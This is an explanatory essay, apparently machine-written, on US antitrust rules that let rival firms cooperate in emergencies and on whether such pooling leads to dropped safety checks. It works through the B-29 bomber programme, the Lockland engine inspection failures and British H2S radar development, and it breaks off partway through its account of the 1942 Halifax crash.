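# What safety practices are dropped when rival technology firms cooperate in an emergency

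## How rivals are allowed to cooperate in an emergency, and what counts as a safeguard

In emergency pooling, competing firms share designs, patents, factories, staff or data because of a declared or perceived emergency. Governments have encouraged it in wars, epidemics and security crises, usually because no single firm could make enough of a product in time. American aircraft makers pooled resources in the Second World War, as did drug companies in 2020 and AI companies in 2026.

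When rivals pool resources, they are nearly always in a hurry, and firms in a hurry drop things, possibly including safeguards. A safeguard is any step meant to catch a dangerous fault before or after release, such as a design review, a test, an outside approval, or monitoring of the product in use. It is hard to show that cooperation caused safeguards to be dropped or kept, partly because the law that lets rivals cooperate is mostly about prices and hardly at all about safety.

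### Why rivals need permission

Antitrust law, called competition law in most other countries, forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. It rests on the premise that rivalry pushes firms to produce as cheaply as possible and to set prices close to cost. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that American courts judge most cooperation between rivals by a "rule of reason", under which they decide whether the arrangement is on balance good or bad for competition. A few kinds of agreement, such as bare agreements to fix prices or divide up markets, are illegal "per se", which means courts do not weigh their effects on competition.

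Courts view an agreement to limit output much like an agreement on price, since scarcity raises prices. Agreements on timing and design are less clear-cut. If two firms agree on a release date, buyers lose the earlier release that competition might have produced, and if they agree on one design, buyers lose the alternatives. But a joint design can also lead to a product that neither firm could have made alone.

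The antitrust penalties are heavy enough to make lawyers cautious. Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020), in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, list criminal prosecution, class actions for triple damages, and each participant's liability for the harm done by all.

Firms that agree to hold back a product because it is dangerous cannot count on the danger as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court refused to consider that argument. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* quotes the passage in which the Court confined the rule of reason to a restraint's "impact on competitive conditions".

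### From wartime favours to a statute

During the First World War, the United States relaxed antitrust enforcement informally. President Wilson thought it unfair to place enormous orders with firms and then forbid the cooperation needed to fill them, and his Attorney General suspended most major antitrust cases until the fighting ended (Banks, 2021, *Competition policy during pandemics*).

During the Second World War, the United States relaxed antitrust enforcement in two steps. On 20 March 1942 President Roosevelt approved an agreement among the War, Navy and Justice Departments to postpone antitrust investigations and trials that interfered with war production. Congress suspended the time limits for those cases so that prosecutors could return to them later. In June, a new law let the chairman of the War Production Board, the agency that ran industrial mobilisation, ask firms to act together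 if he consulted the Attorney General and certified that the war required the joint action. Firms that complied were exempt from the antitrust laws. *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952) notes in a footnote that the Attorney General had a right to be consulted but no veto, which mattered a good deal to what came next.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, let the President ask firms to make "voluntary agreements". This time, no official could make the request without the Attorney General's approval. Within about a year the government had approved some 30 agreements. Many set up what the Army called integration committees, in which the makers of a given weapon exchanged technical information, lent each other supplies and equipment, and recommended fixes for production problems, while the armed forces kept the final decisions. Outside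 an approved agreement, the antitrust laws still applied in full. Abrams, who worked in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division during the war, wrote that firms could obtain immunity only in the way Congress had laid down. An official's informal approval was not enough, as the Supreme Court had held in 1940 in a price-fixing case that grew out of the New Deal.

Written safeguards were not always followed. In October 1950 the Justice Department set conditions for the committees of businessmen who advised the mobilisation agencies. A government official had to call and chair each meeting and write the agenda, someone had to keep full minutes, and the committee could only advise. By March 1951 private firms were complaining that committees had met without a government chairman, that industry was writing the agendas, and that many committees were making decisions themselves. By September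 the department had a list of eighteen improper practices.

In 1975 Congress replaced outright immunity with a defence that a firm could raise in court if it proved good faith. In 1991 it dropped the good-faith test as vague and too hard to meet. In 2009 Congress extended the life of an agreement from two years to five and widened the permitted purpose from preparedness and extra production capacity to "national defense" in general, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the statute.

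### A voluntary agreement, step by step

The current text of section 708, in the U.S. Code, sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows.

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to take in a pandemic. The President may hand the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed, who becomes the agreement's sponsor.
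2. The sponsor consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, at least ten days before talking to industry, and needs the Attorney General's approval to begin those talks.
3. The sponsor or a delegate chairs the meetings that draft the agreement. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. A public notice appears at least seven days ahead, and outsiders may come unless the subject falls under a legal exception, such as military or trade secrets. A verbatim transcript goes to both antitrust agencies.
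4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must find, also in writing, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
5. While the agreement runs, a federal employee attends every meeting, the firms keep records and open them to inspection, and the antitrust agencies monitor what the firms do. The sponsor or the Attorney General can end the agreement at any time. Otherwise it lapses after five years unless both renew their findings.

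In return, a participating firm gets a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits under federal and state law. The firm must prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct fell within the agreement, and that the government authorised and actively supervised the arrangement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the firm acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the defence probably does not cover suits under state consumer protection law. Toto and colleagues argue that it should, because plaintiffs can otherwise bring the same complaint under that law.

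The process can move faster if an event degrades or destroys critical infrastructure and the President personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary to deal with the result. The sponsor can then skip the ten-day consultation, and the President can publish the rules and notices as soon as is practicable.

The procedure is in use. In May 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency drafted an agreement on medical supplies that limited the defence to acts its own officials oversaw and approved. On 11 June 2026 President Trump delegated the section 708 powers to the Secretary of War, citing bottlenecks in munitions production (Federal Register, 2026). *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official, Michael Cadenazzi, said five days later that the aim was to let suppliers discuss supply-chain problems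 and "essentially collude". Most of the Act's other powers carried an expiry date of 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that section 708 has no expiry date, so the power to sponsor an agreement remains available even if those other powers lapse.

These procedures all protect competition. None of them requires a safety regulator to take part or the product to be tested, and the defence they provide applies only to antitrust law. A firm that joins a voluntary agreement must still follow the safety laws that already applied to it. So when a joint programme drops a test, a regulator, a military buyer or the firm has made that decision separately.

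### The lighter instrument

Section 708 is slow, and many firms want only some assurance that they won't be prosecuted. They can get this by asking for a business review letter. The firms describe their plan, and the Antitrust Division tells them whether it intends to challenge it. In 2020 the two antitrust agencies promised to answer public-health requests within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. The Division cleared plans from medical distributors working with the government on shortages and from antibody makers that wanted to share information about manufacturing capacity. In the distributors' case, it relied partly on government oversight and on a promise not to share competitively sensitive information or negotiate prices or output.

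A letter gives weaker protection than section 708, since it states what one enforcer intends and creates no statutory defence. In practice, though, it has protected firms well. When Toto and colleagues wrote in April 2020, the Justice Department had never brought a criminal indictment against a party to a business review. They also point to a statute for joint research and production ventures, under which firms that notify the agencies in advance face only actual damages and a rule-of-reason test if someone sues. Banks argues that the general guidance was too vague if distributors of masks and gowns felt they needed a letter before helping in a pandemic, and would have preferred the agencies to announce specific safe harbours.

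### Did production need the relief?

Wilson's argument still has defenders. Banks holds that the United States had little choice but to relax its antitrust laws in both world wars, and points out that by the end of the first, American factories were making aircraft engines at a rate of nearly 50,000 a year. Output did rise under the relief, but without a comparable case in which the laws stayed in force, we can't tell from this figure how much of the rise came from letting rivals cooperate and how much from huge government orders.

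Thurman Arnold, who ran the Antitrust Division when the next war came, took the opposite view. He thought enforcement mattered more in wartime, because a government that suddenly has to buy vast quantities from a few suppliers is easy to exploit. The best example was Standard Oil, which had divided world markets with the German chemical firm I.G. Farben and agreed not to enter the rubber business without the German firm's consent. That left the United States badly placed when it needed rubber for the war. Arnold won some patents for public use in a settlement but lost the larger argument about wartime enforcement. The War and Navy Departments vetoed many of the Division's cases. *Antitrust Enforcement During National Crises* (Crane, 2008) reports that an attempt in 1942 to indict the chairman of the Union Pacific railroad for price-fixing ended with Arnold's quiet removal.

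Another worry is that rivals will keep cooperating after the emergency ends. *Report on Antitrust Implications of Joint Industry Activities under Price Controls* (Sadd, Huth and colleagues, 1975) reviewed four periods of federal control and found that rivals tended to keep exchanging information after the crisis had passed. The government organised hundreds of trades into associations in 1917 and 1918, then took some of them to court in the 1920s. In 1933 it let trade associations write binding industry codes with an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down two years later, but some associations carried on. Between 1939 and 1943 the Justice Department brought 72 criminal and 58 civil cases against trade associations and their members.

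Only eight of the 130 cases came to trial, and the count partly reflects Arnold's energy as a prosecutor, since the period overlaps with his tenure. The same paper also found that the controls of the Second World War led to no comparable litigation, and that the Korean programme avoided the earlier problems, a result it links to the Justice Department's strict standards for committees. The Korean mobilisation was also smaller, with a planned peak of about a fifth of national output. Still, the pattern suggests that emergency cooperation persists where the government sets it up loosely, and is easier to end where officials chair the meetings, keep the minutes and set an end date at the start.

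### What firms pool

Patents are the simplest thing to share, because each firm can use the others' inventions and still build its own version. Pooling production goes further. By early 1952 the government had approved six pools of small manufacturers, in places such as Omaha and Peoria. Their members combined capital and machinery to win defence contracts that none could have handled alone.

Firms can also share test data and technical experience while making their own products or making the same product in separate plants, as participants in the B-47 bomber and J-47 jet engine agreements did. Or they can agree on a common standard, a specification that lets one firm's product work with another's, and still compete on everything else.

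Agreements to hold back are the form of pooling least favored under antitrust law, because they cut output on purpose. They are also the only form whose whole effect can be to leave more time for safeguards. In 1951 Boston's newspapers agreed to put fewer copies on the newsstands, to save newsprint wasted on unsold papers. Under another agreement, a committee of lenders would tell a banker whether it thought a proposed loan inflationary, but the banker could still make the loan. Whether AI companies may agree to pause in this way is now in dispute. They have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave room for much joint safety work.

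### The chain of safeguards

Safeguards follow a rough order. People outside the design team review the design on paper. Engineers test parts and prototypes, then try the whole product in conditions close to real use. An outside body, such as a regulator or a military buyer, approves it. Once the factory is running, inspectors check what it produces, sometimes with a lot release test, which each manufactured batch must pass before anyone uses it. After release, someone collects reports of problems and can repair or recall the product. A design review can find errors of reasoning before anything is built, a batch test finds manufacturing defects in a sound design, and monitoring after release finds faults too rare to appear in a trial of reasonable size.

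Five things can happen to a safeguard when work is rushed. All five happen in a hypothetical case where two rival firms agree to build a ventilator together during an epidemic.

| Safeguard | Ordinary practice | What the two firms do | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Six weeks | Two weeks | Shortened |
| 1,000-hour endurance test | Before the factory starts | While the factory is already building | Overlapped |
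| Regulator's approval | Before sale | Before sale | Kept |
| Study of wear over a year | Before release | On machines already in hospitals | Deferred |
| Test of a sample from each batch | Every batch | None | Skipped |

Starting mass production before the design has finished testing is called concurrency. The endurance test still runs for its full 1,000 hours and produces the same information, but acting on a failure becomes more expensive. If a valve cracks at hour 900, the firms may already have 4,000 machines with that valve, and they must rebuild them, scrap them, or convince themselves that the crack doesn't matter. A shortened check, such as the two-week review, may instead never find the error. A deferred study is indistinguishable from a skipped one on the day of release, and it stays that way unless someone is assigned to do it, with funding and a deadline.

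### Haste or pooling?

Either of those firms might well have made the same cuts working alone in the same epidemic, because firms in a hurry drop safeguards even when they aren't cooperating. So neither a missing test nor a careful one in a pooled programme is evidence for or against pooling. The question is what difference pooling made beyond the effects of haste.

Cooperation can reduce safety in several ways. A shared design carries its faults into every firm's product, whereas separate designs would fail separately. Responsibility for testing may also become unclear. The firm that designed a valve may assume that the manufacturer will test it, while the manufacturer assumes that the designer already has. Firms may also stop checking each other's work independently. Suppose each firm's reviewers miss a given fault one time in ten. If both firms review the valve and their mistakes are unrelated,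 both will miss the fault one time in a hundred. If the second firm accepts the first one's report to save two weeks, the fault will be missed one time in ten.

Sharing test data, by contrast, makes faults easier to find. If a fault shows up on average once in 1,000 trials, a firm that runs 1,000 trials has about a 63% chance of seeing it. Three firms that each run 1,000 trials and combine their results have about a 95% chance. A common standard also helps, because one test method makes the results comparable and lets an outside examiner learn one system properly instead of three in a hurry. But the firms can combine their results this way only if they are testing the same part, such as a valve, and if they all miss a fault in that part, all three products will have it.

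To tell whether firms dropped a safety step because they were hurrying or because they were sharing work, investigators would need to compare them with a firm that hurried just as much but shared nothing. Such firms are rare in emergencies because the government usually recruits every capable firm. The next best evidence is the history of each failure, which investigators can sometimes trace to a shared drawing or to a test that each firm thought the other was running. In other cases, the dates show that a firm had cut the step before it shared anything.

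## American warplanes in the Second World War

In 1917 the two strongest American aircraft firms, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, each held patents that other manufacturers needed, and their dispute threatened to delay aircraft production for the First World War. At the government's urging, the manufacturers formed a patent pool, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, whose members could use one another's inventions for a set fee. It lasted long enough to have an entry in *The 1943 Aircraft Year Book* (1943). Members shared only patent rights. Each firm still designed and tested its own aircraft, so the pool did not change their safeguards.

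The pools of the 1940s went much further, and many firms resisted them. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year from an industry that had built fewer than 4,000 in 1938. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the larger makers wanted to enlarge their own plants because they feared that any other plan would create new competitors. Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps, then the Army's air arm, that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. No car maker would turn an existing factory over to war work unless all its rivals did the same.

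The government overcame most of this with public money and then compulsion. It paid 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, and it stopped production of passenger cars after January 1942.

### Building a rival's bomber

The first big pool formed to build the B-24, a heavy bomber designed by Consolidated. Ford would make sets of parts at a huge new plant at Willow Run, Michigan. Consolidated and a reluctant Douglas would assemble them in Texas and Oklahoma.

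In 1941 the Air Corps and the Office of Production Management, the civilian agency then running industrial mobilisation, set up a similar pool for Boeing's B-17. Douglas and Vega, a Lockheed subsidiary, agreed to build the bomber under licence from Boeing. *Pooling Scheme*, a newspaper report sent from San Francisco that June, described the move as unprecedented. The firms shared expertise as well as the licence. A trade association's caption, preserved in Detroit Public Library's *Boeing B-29 Flying Fortresses and Douglas Boston attack bombers*, describes Douglas engineers studying a B-17 at Boeing's Seattle plant, while Boeing built one of Douglas's attack bombers in return. (The library's title has the wrong model number. The Flying Fortress was the B-17.)

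The arrangement worked. According to the aviation history website Aero Vintage, Vega alone built 2,750 B-17s from August 1942 onwards. That was more than a fifth of all B-17s built. The official history calls the three companies one of the war's most effective production teams. But they had the advantage of a mature design, since the B-17 had first flown in 1935, six years before Douglas and Vega agreed to build it.

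Rivals also shared production know-how more generally. In 1942 Donald Douglas, Robert Gross of Lockheed and other West Coast manufacturers formed the Aircraft War Production Council to do this, at about the time Congress created the certificates that could exempt joint war work from antitrust law. A year later *Time* reported that six executives from eastern firms, including Curtiss-Wright, Martin and Bell, had gone to California to set up a national council with them. In *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America listed the councils among the industry's contributions to the war while arguing that the government had allowed manufacturers too little profit.

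The government decided most disputes, since it was buying the aircraft and had paid for most of the factories. The Air Corps and the Office of Production Management pressed unwilling suppliers to accept new firms in their fields. A Joint Aircraft Committee of the Army, the Navy and the British decided which equipment to standardise. The Army made companies replace executives it thought inefficient. A liaison committee was supposed to coordinate B-29 production at the Boeing, Bell and Martin plants, but the Army decided what went into the aircraft. In April 1943 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, put Brigadier General Kenneth Wolfe in charge of a special project to get the bomber into combat.

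### Ordering the B-29 before it flew

In November 1939 Arnold had asked for a bomber with a radius of 2,000 miles. Five companies received the request in January 1940, and the Air Corps ranked Boeing's design first. In April 1941 officials inspected a full-size wooden mock-up. On 17 May the Air Corps authorised Boeing to start manufacturing when ready, although it had only the mock-up and a mass of blueprints to judge by.

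This was concurrency on a very large scale, and people involved called it the "three-billion-dollar gamble". *The VLR Project*, the chapter of the official history that covers the bomber, contrasts it with the B-17. The Air Corps waited until six months after the B-17's first successful test flight to order thirteen aircraft, and received the first a year later. The B-29 first flew sixteen months after the go-ahead.

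The B-29 was not the only bomber to go into production soon after its prototype first flew. A table in *The Production Record*, another chapter of the same history, gives dates for twelve wartime aircraft. The B-26, a medium bomber that Martin designed and built, went from the first flight of its prototype to the first production aircraft in three months, compared with ten months for the B-29. The B-29 differed in the size of the order and in how much of the aircraft was new, including a pressurised cabin, remote-controlled gun turrets and an engine that Wright Aeronautical was still developing.

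6th Bomb Group, a website about one of the units that flew the bomber, gives the early orders. The official history gives the dates of the flights and the first production aircraft.

| Date | On order | Built | Fit to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | 250 | None | None |
| December 1941 | 500 | None | None |
| September 1942 | 1,664 | First prototype flies | One, on test |
| July 1943 | More than 1,664 | First production aircraft, after three prototypes | Two prototypes on test, the third destroyed |
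| June 1944 | More than 1,664 | Nearly 500 | About 50 attack Japan on the 15th |

The first prototype made 22 test flights between 21 September and 28 December 1942. The second caught fire in the air on 18 February 1943 and crashed into a factory near Boeing's Seattle airfield. The crash killed about twenty people on the ground, as well as the test pilot Eddie Allen and ten engineers, among them the people at Boeing who knew the aircraft best.

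The test flight had exposed a dangerous fault before any squadron received the aircraft, but the production schedule left Boeing little time to act on what it had learned. The company spent several months on changes to reduce the risk of fire. In June the third prototype made eight successful flights, and Boeing then handed it and the first prototype to the Army at Wichita for armament and accelerated testing. The first production aircraft came off the line in July, when the Army was only beginning its own intensive tests.

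The B-29's engine, the Wright R-3350, was in trouble before the rush began. HistoryNet traces part of the problem to 1939, when Wright moved engineers off the R-3350 to work on an extremely complicated 42-cylinder design that never went into service. Wright brought them back once the R-3350 became urgent, but by then the company was trying to finish developing the engine while mass-producing it.

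### Delivered but not ready

The Army had a system for accepting unfinished aircraft. Manufacturers had asked the Army to freeze designs so that assembly lines could run steadily, but combat units kept asking for more armour, more fuel or different guns. So factories built a standard model, and separate modification centres, many of them airline workshops at first, altered it afterwards. The first centre opened in Wyoming in January 1942. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

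The centres fitted aircraft out for particular theatres of war, for example with dust protection for the desert, and corrected faults that testing would normally have found before production. The B-29 needed a great deal of correction. One centre in Birmingham, Alabama, with 8,000 to 9,000 workers, used most of its capacity on the bomber. *The Production Record* concludes that the B-29 "in a very real sense had its service testing in combat". The Army had deferred much of this testing, in which military crews use an aircraft much as they would in war, until after delivery.

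Some of the unreadiness also came from counting aircraft delivered instead of aircraft fit to use. In 1939 Arnold had spent his available money on complete aeroplanes, expecting funds for spare parts to follow, but those funds took more than a year to arrive. Manufacturers also sometimes neglected spares because they wanted a good delivery record. In May 1941 one fighter group reported that an average of 30% of its aircraft could not fly for lack of parts. By that summer the Air Corps was using about one new aircraft in five to supply parts for the rest.

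Wolfe had planned on having 150 B-29s by 1 March 1944, and Arnold had told the President that the bombing of Japan from China would start then. Roosevelt already thought this too late. Ortensie recounts in *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress* that Arnold went to Kansas after the programme had missed deadlines. Arnold then wrote to the head of the Air Service Command that people had been telling him not to worry about the schedule, and that the B-29 was the "number one priority".

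The repair effort that followed became known as the Battle of Kansas. Army mechanics and Boeing workers spent March and part of April reworking bombers at the airfields where crews were training, often outdoors in bad weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* describes the earlier problems on the assembly lines, where the aircraft needed thousands of changes, from new wiring to new kinds of Plexiglas, and workers made many of them on the spot as they found each fault. Suppliers used to selling reels of wire now had to make complex wiring bundles, and electrical plugs had to work across the wall between pressurised and unpressurised compartments. Prichard (2022), in *A case study in modernization*, adds that late deliveries of key parts repeatedly interrupted a workforce that was still learning to build the aircraft.

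The first units left for Asia that spring, four years after Boeing had submitted its preliminary design. The Army had originally expected five.

### Engine inspection at Lockland

The clearest case of a weakened safeguard in the aircraft programme involved a different engine, the R-2600, which Wright made at its plant in Lockland, near Cincinnati. It powered the B-25 medium bomber and several Navy aircraft. In January 1943 some of the Army's own inspectors at the plant complained to the Senate's special committee on the defence programme, chaired by Harry Truman, the future president.

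According to the Army's internal account, Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945), the Army Air Forces had given the plant an "A" rating, which made the company chiefly responsible for inspecting its own engines. A small Army staff made spot checks. Witnesses told the committee that the very capable man in charge of company inspection when the Army awarded the rating left soon afterwards, but the plant kept its rating.

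Sixteen witnesses testified in Cincinnati in April 1943. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* quotes the committee's finding that inspectors "were threatened with transfer" if they refused engines that were leaking gasoline. Robert Lovett, the Assistant Secretary of War for Air, sent a team to the plant, and within days it reported "unsafe material" in engines ready to ship. On 22 April the Army cut the rating to B and told Wright to restore the original test-stand running time for new engines, which was twice the current time. The Army also ordered a trace of every engine Lockland had delivered to it in the three months before 17 March. When inspectors rechecked spare parts, nearly all their checks showed about 30% outside blueprint tolerances.

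The Army and the committee disagreed sharply over how many defective engines had reached aircraft. An Army investigation led by Lieutenant General William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, admitted careless inspection but found no support for the belief that many defective engines had left the plant. The committee called this conclusion "wishful thinking" and pointed out that Knudsen's team had looked at the plant after the company knew about the worst complaints.

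Wright's parent company, Curtiss-Wright, issued a denial, which Time also printed, in which its head, Guy Vaughan, said that Wright had never sold products "known to the company" to contain defective or substandard parts. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson similarly said that no engine "known to be defective" had entered service. Both claims are narrow, because the complaint was that Wright inspected too little, and a firm that inspects too little can sell defective parts without knowing it. The Justice Department meanwhile sued Wright and eight of its officers for damages.

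Arthur Nutt, an engineer at Wright, gave a different account in papers posted on an aircraft-engine history forum (sithomas, 2023, *Lockland Investigation*). He blamed a disgruntled inspector who, he wrote, had rejected a small gear because a drop of acid had marked it, and had been overruled by the chief Army inspector. Nutt also thought the committee's report served Truman's ambition to become vice president. His account may be true of that gear, but it doesn't explain the halved test time or the spare parts.

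The engines' later record partly supports the company. The Army tracked R-2600s built at Lockland between January and April 1943 and found that they averaged 669 flying hours each. A separate group of 100 engines, made just before the reforms, averaged more than 775 hours of running time. The Army judged both groups satisfactory, and the Navy also reported good service from the type. However, a few engines could have failed early and killed a crew without changing these averages much. The Army did not prepare a similar report on engines built after the reforms, so there is no before-and-after comparison.

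Accident figures would help settle the question, but the best-known number from the time is only an allegation. According to *U.S. Steel Tests*, a wire report printed in March 1943, Truman promised to investigate claims that defective engines had caused 30% of warplane crashes. The Army's service histories make so large a share hard to believe for Lockland's engines.

Restoring the inspections slowed production. Lockland made 1,481 of a planned 1,800 engines in April and 829 of a planned 1,700 in May. Time later reported that output had fallen 85% from its March peak. The Navy thought the lost production was out of proportion to the faults. Wright blamed the Army for the slowdown. The Army replied that it had not changed its standards for an acceptable engine, and one of its inspectors at the plant accused the company of stalling. If the standards had not changed, Lockland had reached its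 record March output partly by not applying them.

### Which failures came from sharing?

Lockland is a useful comparison because Wright halved the test time and let inspection decay there with no rival involved. Wright allowed some licences but preferred to open branch plants under its own control, and Lockland was one of them. Pratt & Whitney, the other large engine maker, licensed its designs widely. Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and Nash-Kelvinator built about 209,000 engines under its licences, while Pratt & Whitney built 130,000 itself. Curtiss-Wright had another failure that did not involve a pool. By July 1943, its new plant in Columbus, Ohio, had not produced a single Helldiver dive bomber that the Navy considered fit for combat.

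Aircraft firms were short of trained inspectors whether or not they shared designs. Major General Oliver Echols, who oversaw Army aircraft procurement, wrote in July 1943 that every rapidly expanding aircraft plant had the same difficulty as Lockland in finding enough of them. The five leading airframe companies had employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. Companies that pooled designs could copy drawings faster than they could produce experienced inspectors.

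Sharing production among firms cannot have caused the worst B-29 accident. Boeing had designed and built the prototype in which Allen died, using engines from Wright, and it crashed five months before any production B-29 existed. The fires came from an immature engine and its installation, so a single firm building every aircraft would have had the same problem. Most of the changes that piled up in Kansas also look like the result of concurrency rather than sharing, since Bell's plant was still struggling to get into production in 1943 and Boeing had built most of the early aircraft.

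Spreading production made those changes harder to manage. When workers at one plant corrected a fault, someone had to pass the correction on to the other plants, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as difficult across Boeing's plants in Renton and Wichita, Bell's in Georgia and Martin's in Nebraska. Bombers of the same model could leave different plants with different faults. But two of the four plants belonged to Boeing, so part of the difficulty came from having several factories and would have arisen even within one company.

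The B-17 suggests that sharing a design is not dangerous in itself. Three rival firms built it from one design, and the result was among the best production efforts of the war. The comparison with the B-29 is imperfect, because the B-29 was much more complicated, but the most obvious difference is that Boeing had years to find the B-17's faults before other firms had to build it. With the B-29, the other firms were copying drawings that were still changing.

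The Army did have partial insurance against a bad B-29 design, because it had also ordered prototypes of a rival bomber, Consolidated's B-32. The B-32 flew two weeks before the B-29, but the first prototype crashed in May 1943 after thirty flights, and design changes delayed the rest so much that only a few saw combat at the very end of the war. Both bombers also used Wright's R-3350 engine, so a fundamental fault in it could have grounded both.

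### The case for hurrying

Arnold estimated that normal procurement could not have delivered the B-29 before 1945. He had a recent example in Douglas's XB-19, a giant bomber that the Air Corps ordered in 1936. It first flew in 1941 and never went into production. A B-29 developed the ordinary way might not have been ready before the war ended.

*The Production Record* defends the modification centres in the same way. It argues that until 1944 the Army could have substantially reduced the burden of later changes only by accepting "unacceptable delays in production". Its table shows that aircraft begun before 1939, excluding the unusually delayed B-17, took about four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th delivery, while those begun later took about three. Concurrency, larger orders and new factories all contributed to the difference. If the bombers shortened the fighting,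 a fifteen-month delay could have led to far more deaths than flying unfinished aircraft did.

This defence is much stronger for the order of May 1941 than for the scramble of early 1944. The 1941 order may have saved a year or more. The March deadline served a plan to bomb Japan from China, which Roosevelt wanted partly to encourage the Chinese government. The official history describes the supply system for those bases as "fantastically uneconomic and barely workable", and says that neither the American commander in China nor Washington expected a knockout blow from them. Much better bases would soon be available. On 15 June 1944, the day B-29s first bombed Japan, American marines landed on Saipan in the Mariana Islands, from which a second and better-supplied bomber force later operated.

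The main loss from a few more months of testing in Kansas would therefore have been the raids from China. The crews on those raids were flying combat missions in an aircraft whose service test was not finished, even if, as the Army might reply, the raids were the test and gave the crews who later flew from the Marianas a better aircraft.

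## Radar and the proximity fuze, 1940–1945

In September 1940, a British delegation brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. This small copper device generated powerful, very short radio waves for radar, which detects objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Shorter waves let a small aerial form a narrow beam, which can separate a ship or a town from its surroundings. Existing vacuum tubes could not produce very short waves with enough power to be useful at long range, and the radar sets in British aircraft still worked at a wavelength of about 1.5 metres.

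John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, had solved this problem earlier in the year with the cavity magnetron. In this valve, electrons sweep past hollows in a block of copper and produce radio waves, much as a stream of air produces sound in a whistle. It generated thousands of watts at a wavelength of about nine centimetres, so an aerial small enough to fit inside an aircraft could form a useful beam.

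The delegation became known as the Tizard Mission, after Henry Tizard, the scientist who proposed it. It gave the Americans the magnetron without conditions. Britain was busy making other weapons and hoped American factories could produce what its own could not.

American firms then shared the work through government committees. The National Defense Research Committee, which paid for weapons research, had a microwave committee that included engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry. The Radiation Laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October 1940, and the firms supplied parts for its first radar sets. Research contracts usually let a firm keep the patents on its inventions but gave the government free use of them for defence, so officials could pass one firm's circuit to another firm. In Britain, an Admiralty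 committee similarly placed valve research with universities and rival manufacturers.

The Radiation Laboratory grew from about 30 people to nearly 4,000 by August 1945. It built and tested radar sets itself, so the firms did not have to rely only on one another's results.

### The race to build H2S

One British use for the magnetron was a radar that could show bomber crews the ground at night. A 1941 study of bombing photographs had found that most crews were missing their targets by miles. On 1 January 1942 the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), the government's radar laboratory, set up a team under the physicist Bernard Lovell to develop the radar, codenamed H2S.

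Some politicians wanted a simple fixed aerial, because a rotating scanner that drew a map on a screen would be complicated to make. The team flew both that spring and dropped the fixed aerial because the scanner was clearly better.

The choice of valve was harder because a magnetron was a solid block of copper that would probably survive a crash, and German engineers who found one would understand it at once. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted H2S to use a klystron instead, a more fragile valve that the Germans already knew. But in tests the magnetron produced 20 to 30 times as much power. An H2S set could pick out a town 35 miles away with a magnetron, but only 10 miles away with a klystron.

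Meanwhile TRE had fitted an H2S set into V9977, a Halifax heavy bomber. In April the set could detect towns only four or five miles away. By early June, after the laboratory had moved inland to Malvern for fear of a German raid, the set could detect them at 25 to 30 miles. EMI, the electronics firm that was going to manufacture H2S, sent three engineers to look at it over the weekend of 6 and 7 June 1942. One of them was Alan Blumlein, the inventor of stereophonic sound. Lovell flew in the Halifax and got strong echoes from Gloucester and Cheltenham, and the EMI engineers wanted to see this for themselves.

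They took off on Sunday afternoon. About an hour and a half later, people on the ground near the Welsh border saw the Halifax's outer right engine on fire. A wing broke off and the aircraft crashed in a field, killing all eleven people on board. The dead included Blumlein, his EMI colleagues Cecil Browne and Frank Blythen, and the TRE scientist Geoffrey Hensby. The crash destroyed the prototype radar, and Lovell later wrote that he had believed it was the end of H2S.

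### What the investigators found

The wartime inquiry took less than a month. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a database of air crashes, the investigators finished on 1 July and blamed a nut in the engine's valve gear. An RAF fitter had failed to tighten it properly about three hours before the crash. Only people on an approved list received the report, and the government did not announce Blumlein's death for another three years.

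For decades the only account available to outsiders was an index card at the Ministry of Defence. The card suggested that the crew had been trying to restart a failed engine, possibly to power the radar, and that the fire extinguishers might have been empty. So little information came out that Blumlein's wife and Isaac Shoenberg, who ran EMI's research, suspected sabotage.

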